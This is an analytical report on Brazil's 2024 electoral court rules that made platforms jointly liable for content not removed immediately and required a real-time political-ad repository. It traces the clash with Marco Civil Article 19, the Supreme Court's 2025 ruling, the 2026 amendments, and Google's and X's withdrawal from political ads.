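# Brazil's 2024 election rules on platform liability and Google's halt of political ads

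## The electoral court and the law on platforms before 2024

In February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) passed Resolution 23.732, a set of rules on election propaganda for that year's municipal elections. One provision made internet platforms jointly liable with the user who posted for certain content that the platforms failed to take down immediately during the election period. Another required any platform selling political ads to keep a public, searchable repository of them. Google responded by banning political ads in Brazil from May 2024, and the ban still stood at the general election of October 2026.

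The electoral court, not Congress, issued both provisions, and the liability rule departed from a statute Congress had passed ten years earlier. Much of the dispute is therefore about who may make such rules in Brazil.

### A court that also writes the rules

The TSE heads the Electoral Justice, a separate branch of the judiciary that organises elections and judges disputes about them. According to the *Resenha da jurisprudência do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024), a review of Brazilian constitutional case law, 156,854,011 people were eligible to vote in 2022, and the TSE proclaimed the final results on the day of the vote. The court has seven judges. Three are also justices of the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF), which decides constitutional questions, and one of those three presides.

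The TSE's power to write rules rests on three provisions. Article 23, IX, of the Electoral Code lets it issue the instructions it thinks fit for carrying out the Code. Article 57-J of the Elections Law (Law 9.504/1997) requires it to regulate the statute's articles on internet campaigning in light of the technology that exists at each election. Article 105 of the same law adds conditions, set out in its opening paragraph and § 3, which the official gazette of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2024) quotes. By 5 March of an election year, and after hearing the parties in public, the court may issue every instruction needed for the law's "faithful execution". It must respect the "regulatory character" of the task and may not restrict rights or establish sanctions different from those in the statute. Only resolutions published by 5 March apply to the next election.

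On paper, the TSE may fill in the law but not add to it. *Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard?*, an analysis from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, takes the orthodox view that a judicial body's rules should not create new law. But the Elections Law dates from 1997, and its article 57-J requires the court to keep up with technology, so filling in the old statute for a new medium can look a lot like legislating.

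In practice, the court keeps standing rules and amends them before each election. The rules on propaganda are in Resolution 23.610, of December 2019. A 2016 internal rule permits changes only on listed grounds, such as a new statute, a shift in case law or technological development.

### Article 19 and the court-order rule

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965/2014), Brazil's framework law for the internet, set the general rule on when platforms were liable for their users' posts. The article's stated purpose was to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. It covered "application providers", the legal term for online services such as social networks, video sites and search engines. A provider could be held civilly liable for third-party content only if it had received a specific court order and failed, within the technical limits of its service, to make the content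 unavailable by the deadline. This rule applied unless another law provided otherwise, and the Marco Civil dealt separately with copyright and with intimate images published without consent.

A person who wanted a post removed could still complain to the platform, which could delete it under its own terms of use but was not liable if it refused. The person then had to go to a judge, who had to find the post unlawful and identify it precisely enough for the platform to locate it. The platform had no legal duty to act until the judge ordered the removal, and if it complied in time, it was not liable for the period before the order.

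If a complaint alone could make a company liable, a cautious company would delete whatever anyone complained about, lawful or not. CELE describes the rule's aim as avoiding undue monitoring and suppression by providers. But requiring more than a complaint slows removal, and an election leaves little time. The official campaign starts on 16 August, and the first round of voting falls in early October.

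Congress wrote the same rule into electoral law. Under article 57-B, § 4, of the Elections Law, a platform that sells paid boosting (payment to show content to more people) can be liable for damage from the boosted content only if it disobeys a specific order of the Electoral Justice. The rule applies even though stricter liability would be easiest to justify for boosted content, which platforms are paid to distribute. Under article 57-F, a platform hosting irregular propaganda incurs electoral penalties, as opposed to damages, if it fails to act within the time the Electoral Justice sets after notifying it of a decision.

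The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) had also adopted the rule in Resolution 23.610. Its *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), a table of public comments on the 2024 draft, reproduces two of the resolution's articles. Article 32 made penalties depend on notice of a "specific judicial decision", citing both article 57-F and Article 19. Under article 7, which also cited Article 19, electoral judges could not use their "police power", the power to act against irregular propaganda without waiting for a lawsuit, over the content of online propaganda, as opposed to its form or means of delivery.

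### Paid boosting

For years the Elections Law banned all paid campaign advertising on the internet. In 2017 Congress rewrote article 57-C to allow one form, paid boosting. Boosting includes paid placement in search results, so the rules cover Google Search as well as social networks.

Only parties, coalitions, candidates and their representatives may pay to boost campaign content online. A private citizen may campaign online for a candidate but may not pay to boost the message. The buyer must contract directly with a platform that has a seat or branch in Brazil, must use the boosting to promote a candidacy or party, and must label the boosted content. Resolution 23.610 requires each boosted item to carry the taxpayer number of the person or organisation responsible and the words "Propaganda Eleitoral". The fine for breaking article 57-C is R$5,000 to R$30,000, or double the amount spent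 if that is higher.

Campaigns therefore have no lawful substitute if a platform stops selling boosting. They can post for free or take their money to another platform.

Google sold election ads in Brazil under these rules in 2022. Google's *Update to Political Content policy* (2022) required advertisers to comply with local election law and to pause their ads during legally required silent periods. Google also committed to pausing Brazilian election ads itself during those periods. The update took effect on 26 October, four days before the presidential runoff and six days after the TSE banned paid online propaganda around the vote. Google's notice mentions no particular rule, but the timing makes a connection likely.

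### The 2022 precedent

That ban was part of Resolution 23.714, which the TSE adopted on 20 October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election. It covered "knowingly untrue or gravely decontextualised" facts affecting the integrity of the electoral process, including the voting and the count. Justice Edson Fachin, the STF's rapporteur in the challenge that followed, set out the full text in his vote (Fachin, 2022).

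The new resolution mainly shortened the time platforms had to remove content. Resolution 23.610 normally gave a platform at least 24 hours to comply with a removal order. Now the TSE would order immediate removal, with a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 per hour starting two hours after notice. From two days before the vote until three days after it, the platform had one hour instead of two.

The resolution went further in other ways:

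- The TSE's president could extend a decision of the full court to identical content elsewhere, listing the addresses to remove, without a new vote.
- The court could temporarily suspend accounts that systematically produced disinformation about the electoral process.
- If a platform repeatedly disobeyed, the president could suspend access to the whole service for up to 24 hours, and double the period at each further breach.
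- Nobody could run paid election propaganda online from 48 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it.

The Prosecutor-General challenged the resolution at the STF the next day, in the case known as ADI 7261. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), a case analysis from Columbia University, the Prosecutor-General argued that the TSE had created prohibitions, sanctions and procedures that only a statute could create, including fines at levels found nowhere in federal law. The Prosecutor-General also argued that suspending an account amounted to prior restraint, and that the extension power let one judge replicate a ruling that should have come from the full bench. The timing was also awkward, since the resolution appeared more than seven months after the 5 March cut-off in article 105.

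Fachin voted on 25 October to refuse an injunction. With the runoff days away, he wrote, the STF should defer to the TSE and even allow it "an arc of regulatory experimentation" against disinformation. He argued that regulations can do more than copy the statute, and that the drafters of the 1997 law could not have known about fake news. He cited the legal scholar José Jairo Gomes for the view that TSE resolutions have the force of law. On practical grounds, he argued that the time to react between learning of a falsehood online and getting it removed is short, and the potential harm to the election "immeasurable".

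This reasoning is weakest where Fachin treated the resolution as an exercise of the TSE's legitimate police power over election propaganda. The TSE's own Resolution 23.610 had excluded the content of online propaganda from that power because of Article 19. The TSE could change its own resolution, but it had no power to change Article 19, which was a statute.

The STF gave its final ruling on 19 December 2023, upholding the resolution in full by a majority. According to Global Freedom of Expression, Fachin answered the claim that the subject belonged to Congress by noting that the bills on fake news were not yet law, so the TSE had to work with the rules in force. He said the resolution did not amount to censorship because judicial control applied only after publication and during the election period. Justice Alexandre de Moraes agreed and called the resolution a tool of democratic self-defence.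 Moraes had been president of the TSE when it adopted the resolution, so he had held the extension power himself.

Justice André Mendonça dissented in part. He would have struck down the suspension of accounts and of whole platforms, since both silence all future speech to prevent some unlawful speech. He also warned that if the TSE could define fake news this broadly, Congress would have little left to decide in Bill 2630/2020, the main proposal for regulating platforms. Lawyers continued to debate the ruling. Two years later, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261* (Zimpel and Marques, 2025) still examined whether the measures were prior censorship.

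In the ruling, the STF interpreted the TSE's powers generously, two months before the TSE voted on the 2024 rules. Resolution 23.714 had made the court-order system much faster and much more expensive to defy, but each removal still began with a reasoned decision of the TSE or an order from its president identifying the web addresses. The STF had not yet considered a TSE rule that made platforms liable without an order, as the 2024 rules would.

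### How Resolution 23.732 was made

As president of the TSE, Moraes appointed Justice Cármen Lúcia as rapporteur to prepare the 2024 rules. The court published draft texts and held a public hearing on the propaganda rules on 25 January 2024. CELE counts 80 oral and 945 written contributions across all the draft resolutions, a record according to the court. For the propaganda rules alone, Cármen Lúcia reported using 58 suggestions, accepting 96 in part and rejecting 243.

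Article 9-E, the joint-liability article, was not in the draft. The table of contributions, which sets the draft beside each public suggestion and the rapporteur's verdict on it, shows no such article in the draft column and no request to delete or amend one. CELE confirms that the earlier versions lacked it. The closest provision was a paragraph on boosted content, which required the platform to investigate such content and make it unavailable after "notification" that it was unlawful. The paragraph did not specify who had to notify the platform, and it attached no liability.

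Even that worried some contributors. At least eight proposals asked the court to specify a judicial order or judicial notice, and another asked it to cite article 57-B, § 4. Cármen Lúcia rejected them all. Anyone following the process closely could therefore tell that the court was moving away from the court-order rule, but could not tell how far it would go.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral also rejected one contributor's proposal to make platforms responsible for boosted content that contained serious falsehoods about the integrity of the election, and to lift the protection of article 32 in those cases. It listed the proposal among those outside the scope of the draft and without enough support to justify inclusion. This rejection is harder to reconcile with the final resolution, which imposed liability for a much wider range of content, boosted or not.

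The origins of other provisions on platforms are easier to trace. The general duty of platforms to act against illegal content that harms the electoral process was apparently already in the draft. The draft column omits it, but contributors asked the court to delete or reword it, which makes sense only if they had seen the text. The ad repository developed from a one-sentence transparency duty in the draft, which contributors asked the court to expand. Article 9-E has no similarly traceable origin. In her report, Cármen Lúcia mentions that some of the partly accepted proposals came from TSE judges and specialists in digital technology, so the article may have come from them. According to CELE, it surprised the organisations that had participated.

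This matters because Article 105 lets the TSE issue instructions only after hearing the parties, and the court heard them on a text that lacked the most contested article. It is debatable whether this was a legal defect, since a hearing would be pointless if the court could change nothing afterwards, but it was a poor way to make a major change to platform liability.

The TSE approved the resolution by majority on 27 February 2024. The only recorded dissent, from Floriano de Azevedo Marques, concerned a ban on buying an opponent's name as a search keyword. The official gazette with the text is dated Monday 4 March (CELE gives 1 March), one day before the deadline for rules that would apply to the October elections. The resolution took effect on publication.

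## Joint liability for content not removed immediately

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) added two articles on harmful content to the standing propaganda rules. Article 9-D sets out what platforms must do about election falsehoods, and Article 9-E makes platforms liable if they leave certain kinds of content up. Much of the uncertainty about liability arises because Article 9-E does not refer to Article 9-D.

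### The duty of care

Article 9-D requires any platform that allows political-electoral content to adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised" facts that could affect the integrity of the electoral process. These measures include suitable terms of use, complaint channels, better recommendation systems and, in election years, an assessment of the service's impact on the election. The platform may not sell boosting for such falsehoods. If it does, the Electoral Justice can make it run a correction free of charge, with the same reach as the original ad.

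The most concrete duty, in § 2, applies when a platform detects a falsehood of this kind or a user reports one. The platform must then take "immediate and effective" steps to end boosting, monetisation and access, and must investigate the accounts involved. Under § 4, these duties follow from the platform's social function and its duty of care (the obligation to take precautions against foreseeable harm), and they apply even without notice from a judicial authority.

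So a platform has to act without waiting for a judge. Article 9-D does not, however, make it pay damages if it fails to.

### The five risk categories

Article 9-E supplies the liability. During the election period, platforms are jointly liable, "civilly and administratively", when they do not make content and accounts unavailable immediately in five cases:

- antidemocratic acts and information that violate listed articles of the Penal Code, such as those on coups and the violent abolition of democratic rule;
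- notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including the voting and the count;
- grave, direct and immediate threats of violence, or incitement to violence, against electoral judges, prosecutors and staff or the judiciary's buildings;
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideology;
- content made or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, without the labels the resolution requires.

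Joint civil liability means that a person harmed by a post can claim full compensation from the platform, which is usually easier to find and richer than the user. Administrative liability is less clear, because article 9-E contains no fine and article 105 of the Elections Law bars the TSE from creating penalties. A judge who wanted to punish a platform would have to find the penalty elsewhere.

The first category also contains a misprint. It cites article 296 of the Penal Code, on forged public seals, but the TSE evidently meant article 286, which covers incitement, including incitement of the armed forces against the constitutional powers. The STF later made the same mistake in the first published text of its ruling on platform liability, as the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 pointed out in August 2025. The judgment itself cites article 286. The shared error suggests that the STF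 took its list of antidemocratic crimes from the TSE.

### Immediately after what?

Article 9-E sets no starting point for the duty to act immediately. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, list four possibilities: the posting, the platform's knowledge that the content is unlawful, a private notice, or a court order.

The most literal reading of "immediately" counts from the moment of posting, but it is also the least workable, because a platform could comply only by screening everything as it is posted. Poffo, Archegas and Furtado (2024), in *Desafios na regulação de Big Techs*, think the wording does point towards automated detection, and they expect it to lead platforms to remove lawful posts in a grey zone near the five categories.

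Treating either knowledge or private notice as the trigger fits well with Article 9-D, § 2, which requires platforms to act after they detect content or a user reports it. But § 2 covers only election falsehoods. For unlabelled AI content, Article 9-B requires immediate removal, on the platform's initiative or by court order. Resolution 23.732 has no similar provision for threats or hate speech, so the trigger for those would have to be inferred by analogy.

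The duty to remove content can also begin on different dates, depending on whether notice or knowledge triggers it. From a user's report, the platform learns that a video exists and that somebody objects to it, but not whether the video is false. If the duty begins with the report, the platform bears the risk of every mistaken judgement it makes from then on. If it begins only when the platform knows the content is unlawful, the platform has time to check, which might take minutes for a wrong voting date and days for a statistical claim about the count.

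Poffo and colleagues prefer the reading in which platforms are liable only if they disobey a court order. They argue that the resolution doesn't specify what triggers liability, so Article 19 of the statute applies. Article 9-G offers some support, since it requires electoral judges to follow the TSE's database of removal decisions in order to ensure compliance with Article 9-E. That makes sense if Article 9-E is about obeying those decisions, but the reference may also be a slip for Article 9-F, which binds judges to them. However, platforms that disobeyed court orders were already liable, so on this reading Article 9-E would add little beyond the word "jointly" and an undefined administrative liability.

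Given Article 9-D, § 4, the most natural reading seems to be that liability begins when a platform knows of the content or is notified of it. But a company's lawyers could hardly have relied on that reading in 2024, because the TSE had left a contradictory rule in the same resolution.

### The contradiction over boosted content

Article 28, § 4, of Resolution 23.610 repeats the court-order rule for boosted content in article 57-B, § 4, of the Elections Law, and the TSE did not amend it in 2024. Combined with the joint-liability rule, it could produce a perverse result: a platform would be liable without a court order for a false post that nobody paid to promote, but protected until a court order if somebody paid it to spread the same post.

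*Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brasília institute IDP, largely defends the TSE's approach. It resolves the conflict in favour of Article 9-E, which it treats as the later and more specific rule, and leaves Article 28, § 4, to govern ordinary paid propaganda that poses no grave risk. This reasonably reconciles two clauses of one resolution, but it does not deal with article 57-B, § 4, because a resolution does not displace an earlier statute merely by being later or more specific.

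### Objections and replies

The main legal objection to Article 9-E as a whole is that a TSE resolution cannot override the Marco Civil or the Elections Law. Poffo and colleagues add that the American Convention on Human Rights requires restrictions on expression to come from a law in the formal sense, which a TSE resolution is not.

The TSE's defenders reply that the STF upheld its 2022 resolution on disinformation. They argue that if the TSE could make those rules without a new statute, it could also regulate what platforms do before an order arrives. The 2022 decision is a weaker precedent than this argument suggests because, as Poffo and colleagues note, the STF saw no apparent conflict between that resolution and the Marco Civil. Article 9-E conflicts directly with the Marco Civil unless it applies only after a court order. When Poffo and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had challenged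 the new resolution at the STF, and they took no position on whether it was constitutional.

A common practical objection is that liability without a court order encourages platforms to delete lawful posts. Vague categories add to that incentive. The resolution does not define "gravely decontextualised", and campaigns routinely accuse each other of taking things out of context. ARTIGO 19 warns that the STF's later notice rule could lead organised groups to flood platforms with complaints against lawful speech. It also points out that a court that restores a post cannot make up for the time it was offline. In an election, the post may still be offline when people vote.

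Pontalti and colleagues argue that Article 9-E punishes a failure to act diligently against manifest risks and does not presume fault. They would apply each of its categories only where the risk is concrete and measurable. But their report also calls Article 9-E a "duty of result", which suggests that diligence would not be enough. They propose that the TSE define "immediate" as up to 24 hours for incitement to violence, 72 hours for deepfakes and complex disinformation, and five days for cases that need journalistic verification. These limits would help, but the proposal does not specify when each period starts.

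As evidence that platforms need stronger incentives, the report cites a 2022 test in which the campaign group Global Witness submitted ten Portuguese-language ads to Facebook, five with false information about the election and five attacking the electoral process. Facebook approved all of them, including one it had initially rejected. The test is good evidence that a platform's checks on ads can fail, and so a good argument for stricter liability for boosted content. It is a much weaker argument for stricter liability for unpaid posts, because platforms do not approve those one by one.

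### What the STF decided

Two appeals about Article 19, neither related to elections, had been pending at the STF since 2017. One concerned a fake Facebook profile used to insult people, and the other a group on the social network Orkut that mocked a teacher. The court ruled on both on 26 June 2025. According to its summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), it held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because the court-order rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. André Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Edson Fachin dissented. Fachin had written the leading vote in favour of the TSE's 2022 resolution.

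Thirteen motions for clarification followed. The court decided them on 17 June 2026 and declared the ruling final the same day, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Toffoli, in *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, set out the final wording as a list of numbered items. Until Congress passes a new law, the general regime works as follows:

- **Notice (item 3).** A platform is jointly liable for criminal or otherwise unlawful content if it fails to remove it after a private notice. It escapes liability if it shows, after a diligent review, that there was reasonable doubt about whether the content was unlawful. Attacks on a person's honour still require a court order.
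- **Paid content (item 4).** For unlawful ads and boosted posts, the law presumes the platform's fault, even without notice. The platform can rebut this by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The 2025 text had presumed "responsibility", which sounded closer to liability without fault.
- **Grave crimes (item 5).** A platform must immediately remove content that amounts to a crime on a closed list, including antidemocratic acts, terrorism, incitement to discrimination and crimes against women. Liability under this item requires a "systemic failure", meaning inadequate measures of prevention or removal. One isolated post is not enough, although the notice rule can still apply to it.

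Item 5 uses almost the same words as Article 9-E, including "immediate unavailability", but it requires a systemic failure, so liability under the STF's test depends on whether the platform had an adequate system. Article 9-E, as written, can make a platform liable for a single video. The STF's closed list is also narrower, since it does not include election falsehoods as such or unlabelled AI content.

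The most relevant exception is in item 2, which says the new interpretation of Article 19 applies "without prejudice to", or "except for", the specific provisions of electoral law and the TSE's normative acts. The Portuguese word, *ressalvada*, is awkward. ARTIGO 19 observes that it could even suggest electoral rules shield platforms from liability, but thinks the STF more plausibly meant that those rules may modify, supplement or displace the general regime. Pontalti and colleagues also conclude that the electoral regime remains separate.

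### What this leaves open for Article 9-E

The ruling greatly weakens the objection based on Article 19. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026), an entry in Stanford's database of platform-liability law, describes Article 19 as no longer giving platforms general protection from liability. A TSE rule that imposes liability without a court order is now closer to the ordinary law than a rule that requires such an order. Item 2 shows that the STF knew of the TSE's rules and chose to leave them in place.

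The STF left Article 9-E in place but did not uphold it. It did not examine the article, decide whether the TSE had respected article 105, or identify what triggers liability. Item 2 of the STF's thesis preserves both of the conflicting rules on boosted content, since Article 57-B, § 4, is "electoral legislation" and Article 9-E is a TSE normative act. Boselli and colleagues argue that the STF's reasons for limiting Article 19 apply equally to Article 57-B, § 4. They are probably right, but the thesis does not strike that paragraph down.

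It is also unclear whether a platform sued under Article 9-E can argue in its defence that there was reasonable doubt or no systemic failure. The STF ruled out strict liability (liability without fault) only "in the application of the thesis". The decision has effect from 5 August 2025, apart from continuing acts such as older posts that stayed online. The original conflict between Article 9-E and Article 19 therefore remains largely unresolved for the October 2024 municipal elections.

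### The 2026 amendments

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), approved unanimously on 2 March, revised the rules for the 2026 general election. It lengthened Article 9-E without fixing the trigger. The rapporteur was Nunes Marques, one of the three dissenters in the STF case.

The amendment added political violence against women as a risk category and extended the AI category from unlabelled content to any synthetic content that the resolution prohibits. It also added item VI, which makes a platform liable if it knows that the Electoral Justice has ordered content removed and fails to remove identical or substantially equivalent posts, "independently of a new specific court order". Judges may notify other platforms of such orders so that they can act preventively. Platforms must also build a dedicated tool for candidates and parties to report breaches of Article 9-E.

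By itself, Item VI is sensible, since a campaign should not have to sue over every copy of the same video. But it obscures what triggers liability. Boselli and colleagues ask whether, if the TSE had to specify that copies need no new court order, everything else in Article 9-E does need one. The reporting tool suggests otherwise, because reports would matter little if only a court order could trigger liability.

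For boosted content the TSE was clearer. New § 4-A of Article 28 lifts the court-order requirement in four cases:

- false or technically unproven information that discredits the electronic voting system;
- incitement of crimes against the democratic state;
- posts that encourage the subversion of the constitutional order;
- political violence against women.

In these cases § 4-B requires the platform to remove the content without a court order, tell the user why, and offer an appeal. Under § 4-C the person responsible for the post can also ask a court to restore it, but must show that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues say these are the first such rights in the electoral rules but find them too limited. The rights apply to boosted content in the four listed cases, so they mainly benefit campaigns, because only campaigns may boost electoral propaganda. These paragraphs give no equivalent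 guarantee to a voter whose unpaid post is removed under Article 9-E.

The exceptions also strengthen the argument that all other boosted content, including the hate speech and unlabelled AI content that Article 9-E covers, still requires a court order. Boselli and colleagues called on the TSE to state which rule prevails.

### One video under each rule

Suppose that, during the campaign, a user posts a false video about voting machines on Monday. Another user reports it on Tuesday, a court orders its removal on Friday, and the platform takes it down on Saturday. The table shows when the platform's exposure to liability would begin, assuming the video is unlawful and someone can prove harm.

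| Rule | Unpaid video | Boosted video |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 19; for boosting, article 57-B, § 4 | Only if Saturday is past the deadline in Friday's order | The same |
| Article 9-E, from posting | Monday | Monday, if Article 9-E prevails over Article 28, § 4 |
| Article 9-E, from knowledge | When the platform learns the video is unlawful: perhaps Monday, at the latest Friday | The same, if Article 9-E prevails |
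| Article 9-E, from private notice | Tuesday | Tuesday, if Article 9-E prevails |
| Article 9-E, from court order | Friday, if removal on Saturday is not "immediate" | The same, subject to the deadline in the order |
| STF's general rule | After Tuesday's notice, unless there is reasonable doubt | From Monday, with fault presumed unless the platform proves diligence |

For the unpaid video, liability under the original Article 19 and under the notice reading of Article 9-E would begin three days apart, which is a long time for a false video in the last week of a campaign. The STF's general rule is closest to the notice reading, but it gives the platform a defence if the falsehood was hard to verify and sets no deadline for removal. Baker McKenzie reports that the justices discussed deadlines and more detailed requirements for a valid notice but adopted neither. The systemic-failure rule would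 not apply to this one video. If the TSE's own rules govern the case, the general rule is only a comparison because of item 2.

The rules that apply to the boosted video changed in March 2026. Before then, a platform could cite Article 28, § 4, and argue that nothing before Friday counted. Under § 4-A, it can no longer make that argument about a falsehood that discredits the voting machines. But § 4-B does not set a starting point either, and Boselli and colleagues note that the resolution, unlike the STF's rule for paid content, does not expressly waive the need for private notice. A claimant could argue for counting from Monday, when the platform accepted the money, and the platform could argue for counting from Tuesday, when it received the complaint. By Saturday, the platform would have had the complaint for four days and would struggle to call its response immediate, whichever date applied.

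## The ad repository and Google's withdrawal

The liability rule applies to every platform that hosts users' posts, but the repository rule applies only to platforms that sell political ads. A company can therefore avoid the repository rule by no longer selling political ads, as Google did.

### What a seller must disclose

Article 27-A of the TSE's rules requires any platform that sells boosting for political-electoral content to keep a repository of those ads. The repository must show, in real time, each ad's content, cost, payer and the population groups in its audience.

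The platform must also offer an easy-to-use search tool that can:

- find ads by keyword, topic or advertiser's name;
- show the exact amount spent, the dates, the number of people reached and the targeting criteria the advertiser chose;
- supply data in bulk through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another.

The people who see an ad can differ from those the advertiser targeted. An advertiser might target all adults in Recife, while the platform's software shows the ad mostly to young men. Bulk collection matters because municipal elections cover thousands of towns, and nobody can check all those ads one search at a time.

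Platforms already selling boosting in Brazil had 60 days to comply, and new sellers must comply from their first day. The duty is permanent, so it applies even in years without elections. Platforms must also comply to be accredited by the Electoral Justice, and they need that accreditation to sell campaign ads. Article 27-A contains no fine, so the clearest penalty for ignoring it is exclusion from the campaign ad market. A platform that sells only ads about bills or public policy needs no accreditation, but it still needs a repository.

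According to Pontalti and colleagues, the text leaves unclear whether "real time" means daily or nearly instantaneous updates, whether the API is for everyone or only for the Electoral Justice, and how much a platform can reveal about targeting without exposing personal data.

Their comparison with other countries shows how demanding the rule is. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a searchable ad repository with an API, but not to update it in real time or disclose spending. The EU's separate regulation on political ads does require spending figures for each ad and for the whole campaign. British and Indian platform laws require no public ad repository at all. Brazil's rule is weaker on retention. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep each ad on record for a year after it last runs, and the political-ads regulation requires seven years, but Article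 27-A sets no period.

### What counts as political

Article 27-A defines political-electoral content as anything about elections, parties and their alliances, elected offices, office-holders, candidates, government proposals, bills, or political rights such as voting, and anything else connected with the electoral process. The definition applies however the platform classifies the ad.

| Ad | Does the definition cover it? |
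|---|---|
| A candidate asks for votes | Yes |
| An NGO urges Congress to reject a logging bill | Yes, because the ad is about a bill |
| The same NGO asks people to protect forests, without mentioning a bill or politician | Probably not |
| A newspaper promotes an article about a mayor | Yes, because a mayor is an office-holder |
| A bookshop advertises a senator's memoir | Yes, if a court reads the text literally |
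| A charity encourages teenagers to register to vote | Yes, because the ad is about the right to vote |
| A law school advertises a course on electoral law | Arguably, as a matter related to the electoral process |

The NGO's two ads show why classification is difficult. If Congress is about to vote on the logging bill, the general appeal to protect forests may also be about the bill, and software that searches for names and keywords would probably miss the connection.

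News publishers face a similar problem, since they can hardly promote political reporting without mentioning a politician, a party or a bill. The 2024 policy note *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo* recommends legal support for local journalists convicted under the resolution it examines, and a campaign to have the provisions used against them struck down or the resolution revoked.

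For the NGO, however, Article 27-A only requires disclosure. The NGO may still pay to promote its view of a bill, provided the ad is not campaign propaganda, which only parties, candidates and their representatives may boost. A broad definition does less harm in a disclosure rule than in a ban, because covering a borderline ad mainly means adding an entry to a database.

### Other duties attached to ads

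Selling political ads carries other risks. Article 9-D, § 1, bans boosting election falsehoods even if no court has found the claim false, so the seller has to judge for itself whether the claims in an ad are true.

Other rules restrict how campaigns may use boosting. They may pay to promote themselves but not to spread negative propaganda. In search, they may not buy a rival's name, initials or nickname as a keyword, even for an ad that only praises the buyer. The keyword ban is especially awkward for Google, whose search ads depend on keywords. To enforce it before an ad runs, Google would need to compare each campaign's keywords with the names and nicknames of its opponents, some of which may be ordinary words.

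Platforms must also switch off paid election propaganda from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the campaign paid for it earlier. This rule is unlikely to have caused Google's withdrawal, since the company had already promised to pause election ads during the silent periods in 2022. For 2026, the TSE (2026) added a longer blackout, starting 72 hours before the vote, for new AI-made content showing candidates or public figures. It covers free posts as well as ads.

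### Google's ban

On 24 April 2024, Google announced that it would ban political ads in Brazil. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (April 2024)* (2024) defines the banned material as political-electoral content "as regulated by TSE Resolution 23,732/2024" and follows the court's list closely. Google's *Policy update* (2024) sets 1 May as the start date and extends the ban to Shopping ads and ads for products in local shops. Merchants had to check their listings and remove any that broke the new policy.

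The starting date fits the TSE's deadline. Sixty days from 1 March, when some reports said the resolution took effect, ended on 30 April. If the period ran from publication in the official gazette on 4 March, Google would have had until 3 May.

Google's list leaves out two of the court's categories, candidates and office-holders. This makes little difference to campaign ads, which are about elections anyway, but it could matter for the ad for the senator's memoir. Google's list does not clearly cover that ad, although its reference to the resolution might.

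Google moved advertisers it had already verified for Brazilian election ads into its general verification programme and kept their old ads in its public Transparency Center. Google's ban used the court's broad definition, which came from a disclosure rule, so the NGO from the table could no longer advertise against the logging bill on Google at all.

### What Google said, and what others inferred

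Google gave the press almost no explanation. In the statement quoted by the local news site Itabira Online (2024), the company linked the change to the new electoral resolutions taking effect but did not identify the provision it objected to. It also affirmed its commitment to election integrity and promised to keep talking to the authorities.

Google came closer to giving a reason in November 2024, when it announced it would also stop selling political ads in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024), Google's head of government affairs for Europe, named Brazil, France and Canada as places where the company had stopped selling such ads because it had "not been able to comply immediately" with the specific requirements.

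That is a plausible explanation for the ban in May 2024, because sixty days is a short time to build a real-time repository around a new definition, especially without guidance on what "real time" means. It is a poor explanation for why the ban was still in place in October 2026, more than two years later. In the compliance plan it filed with the TSE, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), Google confirmed that it had not sought accreditation because it prohibited political ads, but it did not explain why it still prohibited them.

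Digital Watch's *Google to cease political ads in Brazil ahead of 2024 electoral resolutions* (2024) linked Google's decision to the repository and to the ban on boosting false claims. Cost, the breadth of the definition and liability are possible motives, but Google cited none of them in its statements on Brazil.

Cost probably played some part in Google's withdrawal, although Google already verified election advertisers and published their ads. To comply, it would also have had to meet the real-time and data requirements and find every ad that fell within the wider definition.

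The breadth of the definition seems a stronger explanation, but even with a ban, Google has to identify political ads to block them. The ban changes the consequence of missing one. A platform that sells political ads and misses one has an incomplete repository and may put its accreditation at risk. A platform that bans them can say that the advertiser broke its policy and that it does not offer the service Article 27-A regulates. That defence would be harder to sustain if many political ads got through, because the article applies however the platform classifies them.

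Liability is a weaker explanation for Google's withdrawal than it may appear. Halting political ads reduced Google's exposure over boosted content, but Article 9-E still applied to unpaid videos on YouTube. The STF did not establish a presumption of fault for unlawful paid ads until June 2025, so the presumption may have given Google a reason to stay out but cannot explain the original decision.

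### X left and Meta stayed

In the week the 60-day deadline expired, X removed Brazil from the list of countries where it allowed ads with political content. Brazil was still on the list on Monday 29 April, according to an Agência Estado report carried by Itabira Online. X already excluded Brazil from its separate list for campaign ads, so it gave up only the wider category, which would have required a repository but no accreditation.

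The deadline is an obvious explanation, but the timing also fits X's public fight with the TSE's president, Alexandre de Moraes, and either or both could have been the motive. In early April, X's owner, Elon Musk, had accused Moraes of censorship, and Moraes had placed Musk under investigation in response.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept selling political ads. In a guide on the Electoral Justice's training site, Meta explains how campaigns can confirm the advertiser's identity, add a "Propaganda Eleitoral" label and mark an ad as concerning social issues, elections or politics. Meta also explains how to return unspent advertising money to a campaign's bank account. Anyone can search Meta's Ad Library without an account.

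Meta's decision shows that a large company could find the Brazilian rules commercially tolerable. It does not prove that Meta met every requirement of Article 27-A, or that Google could have met them as easily. Meta's advertising category already included social issues, so the court's broad definition would have been less of a change for Meta.

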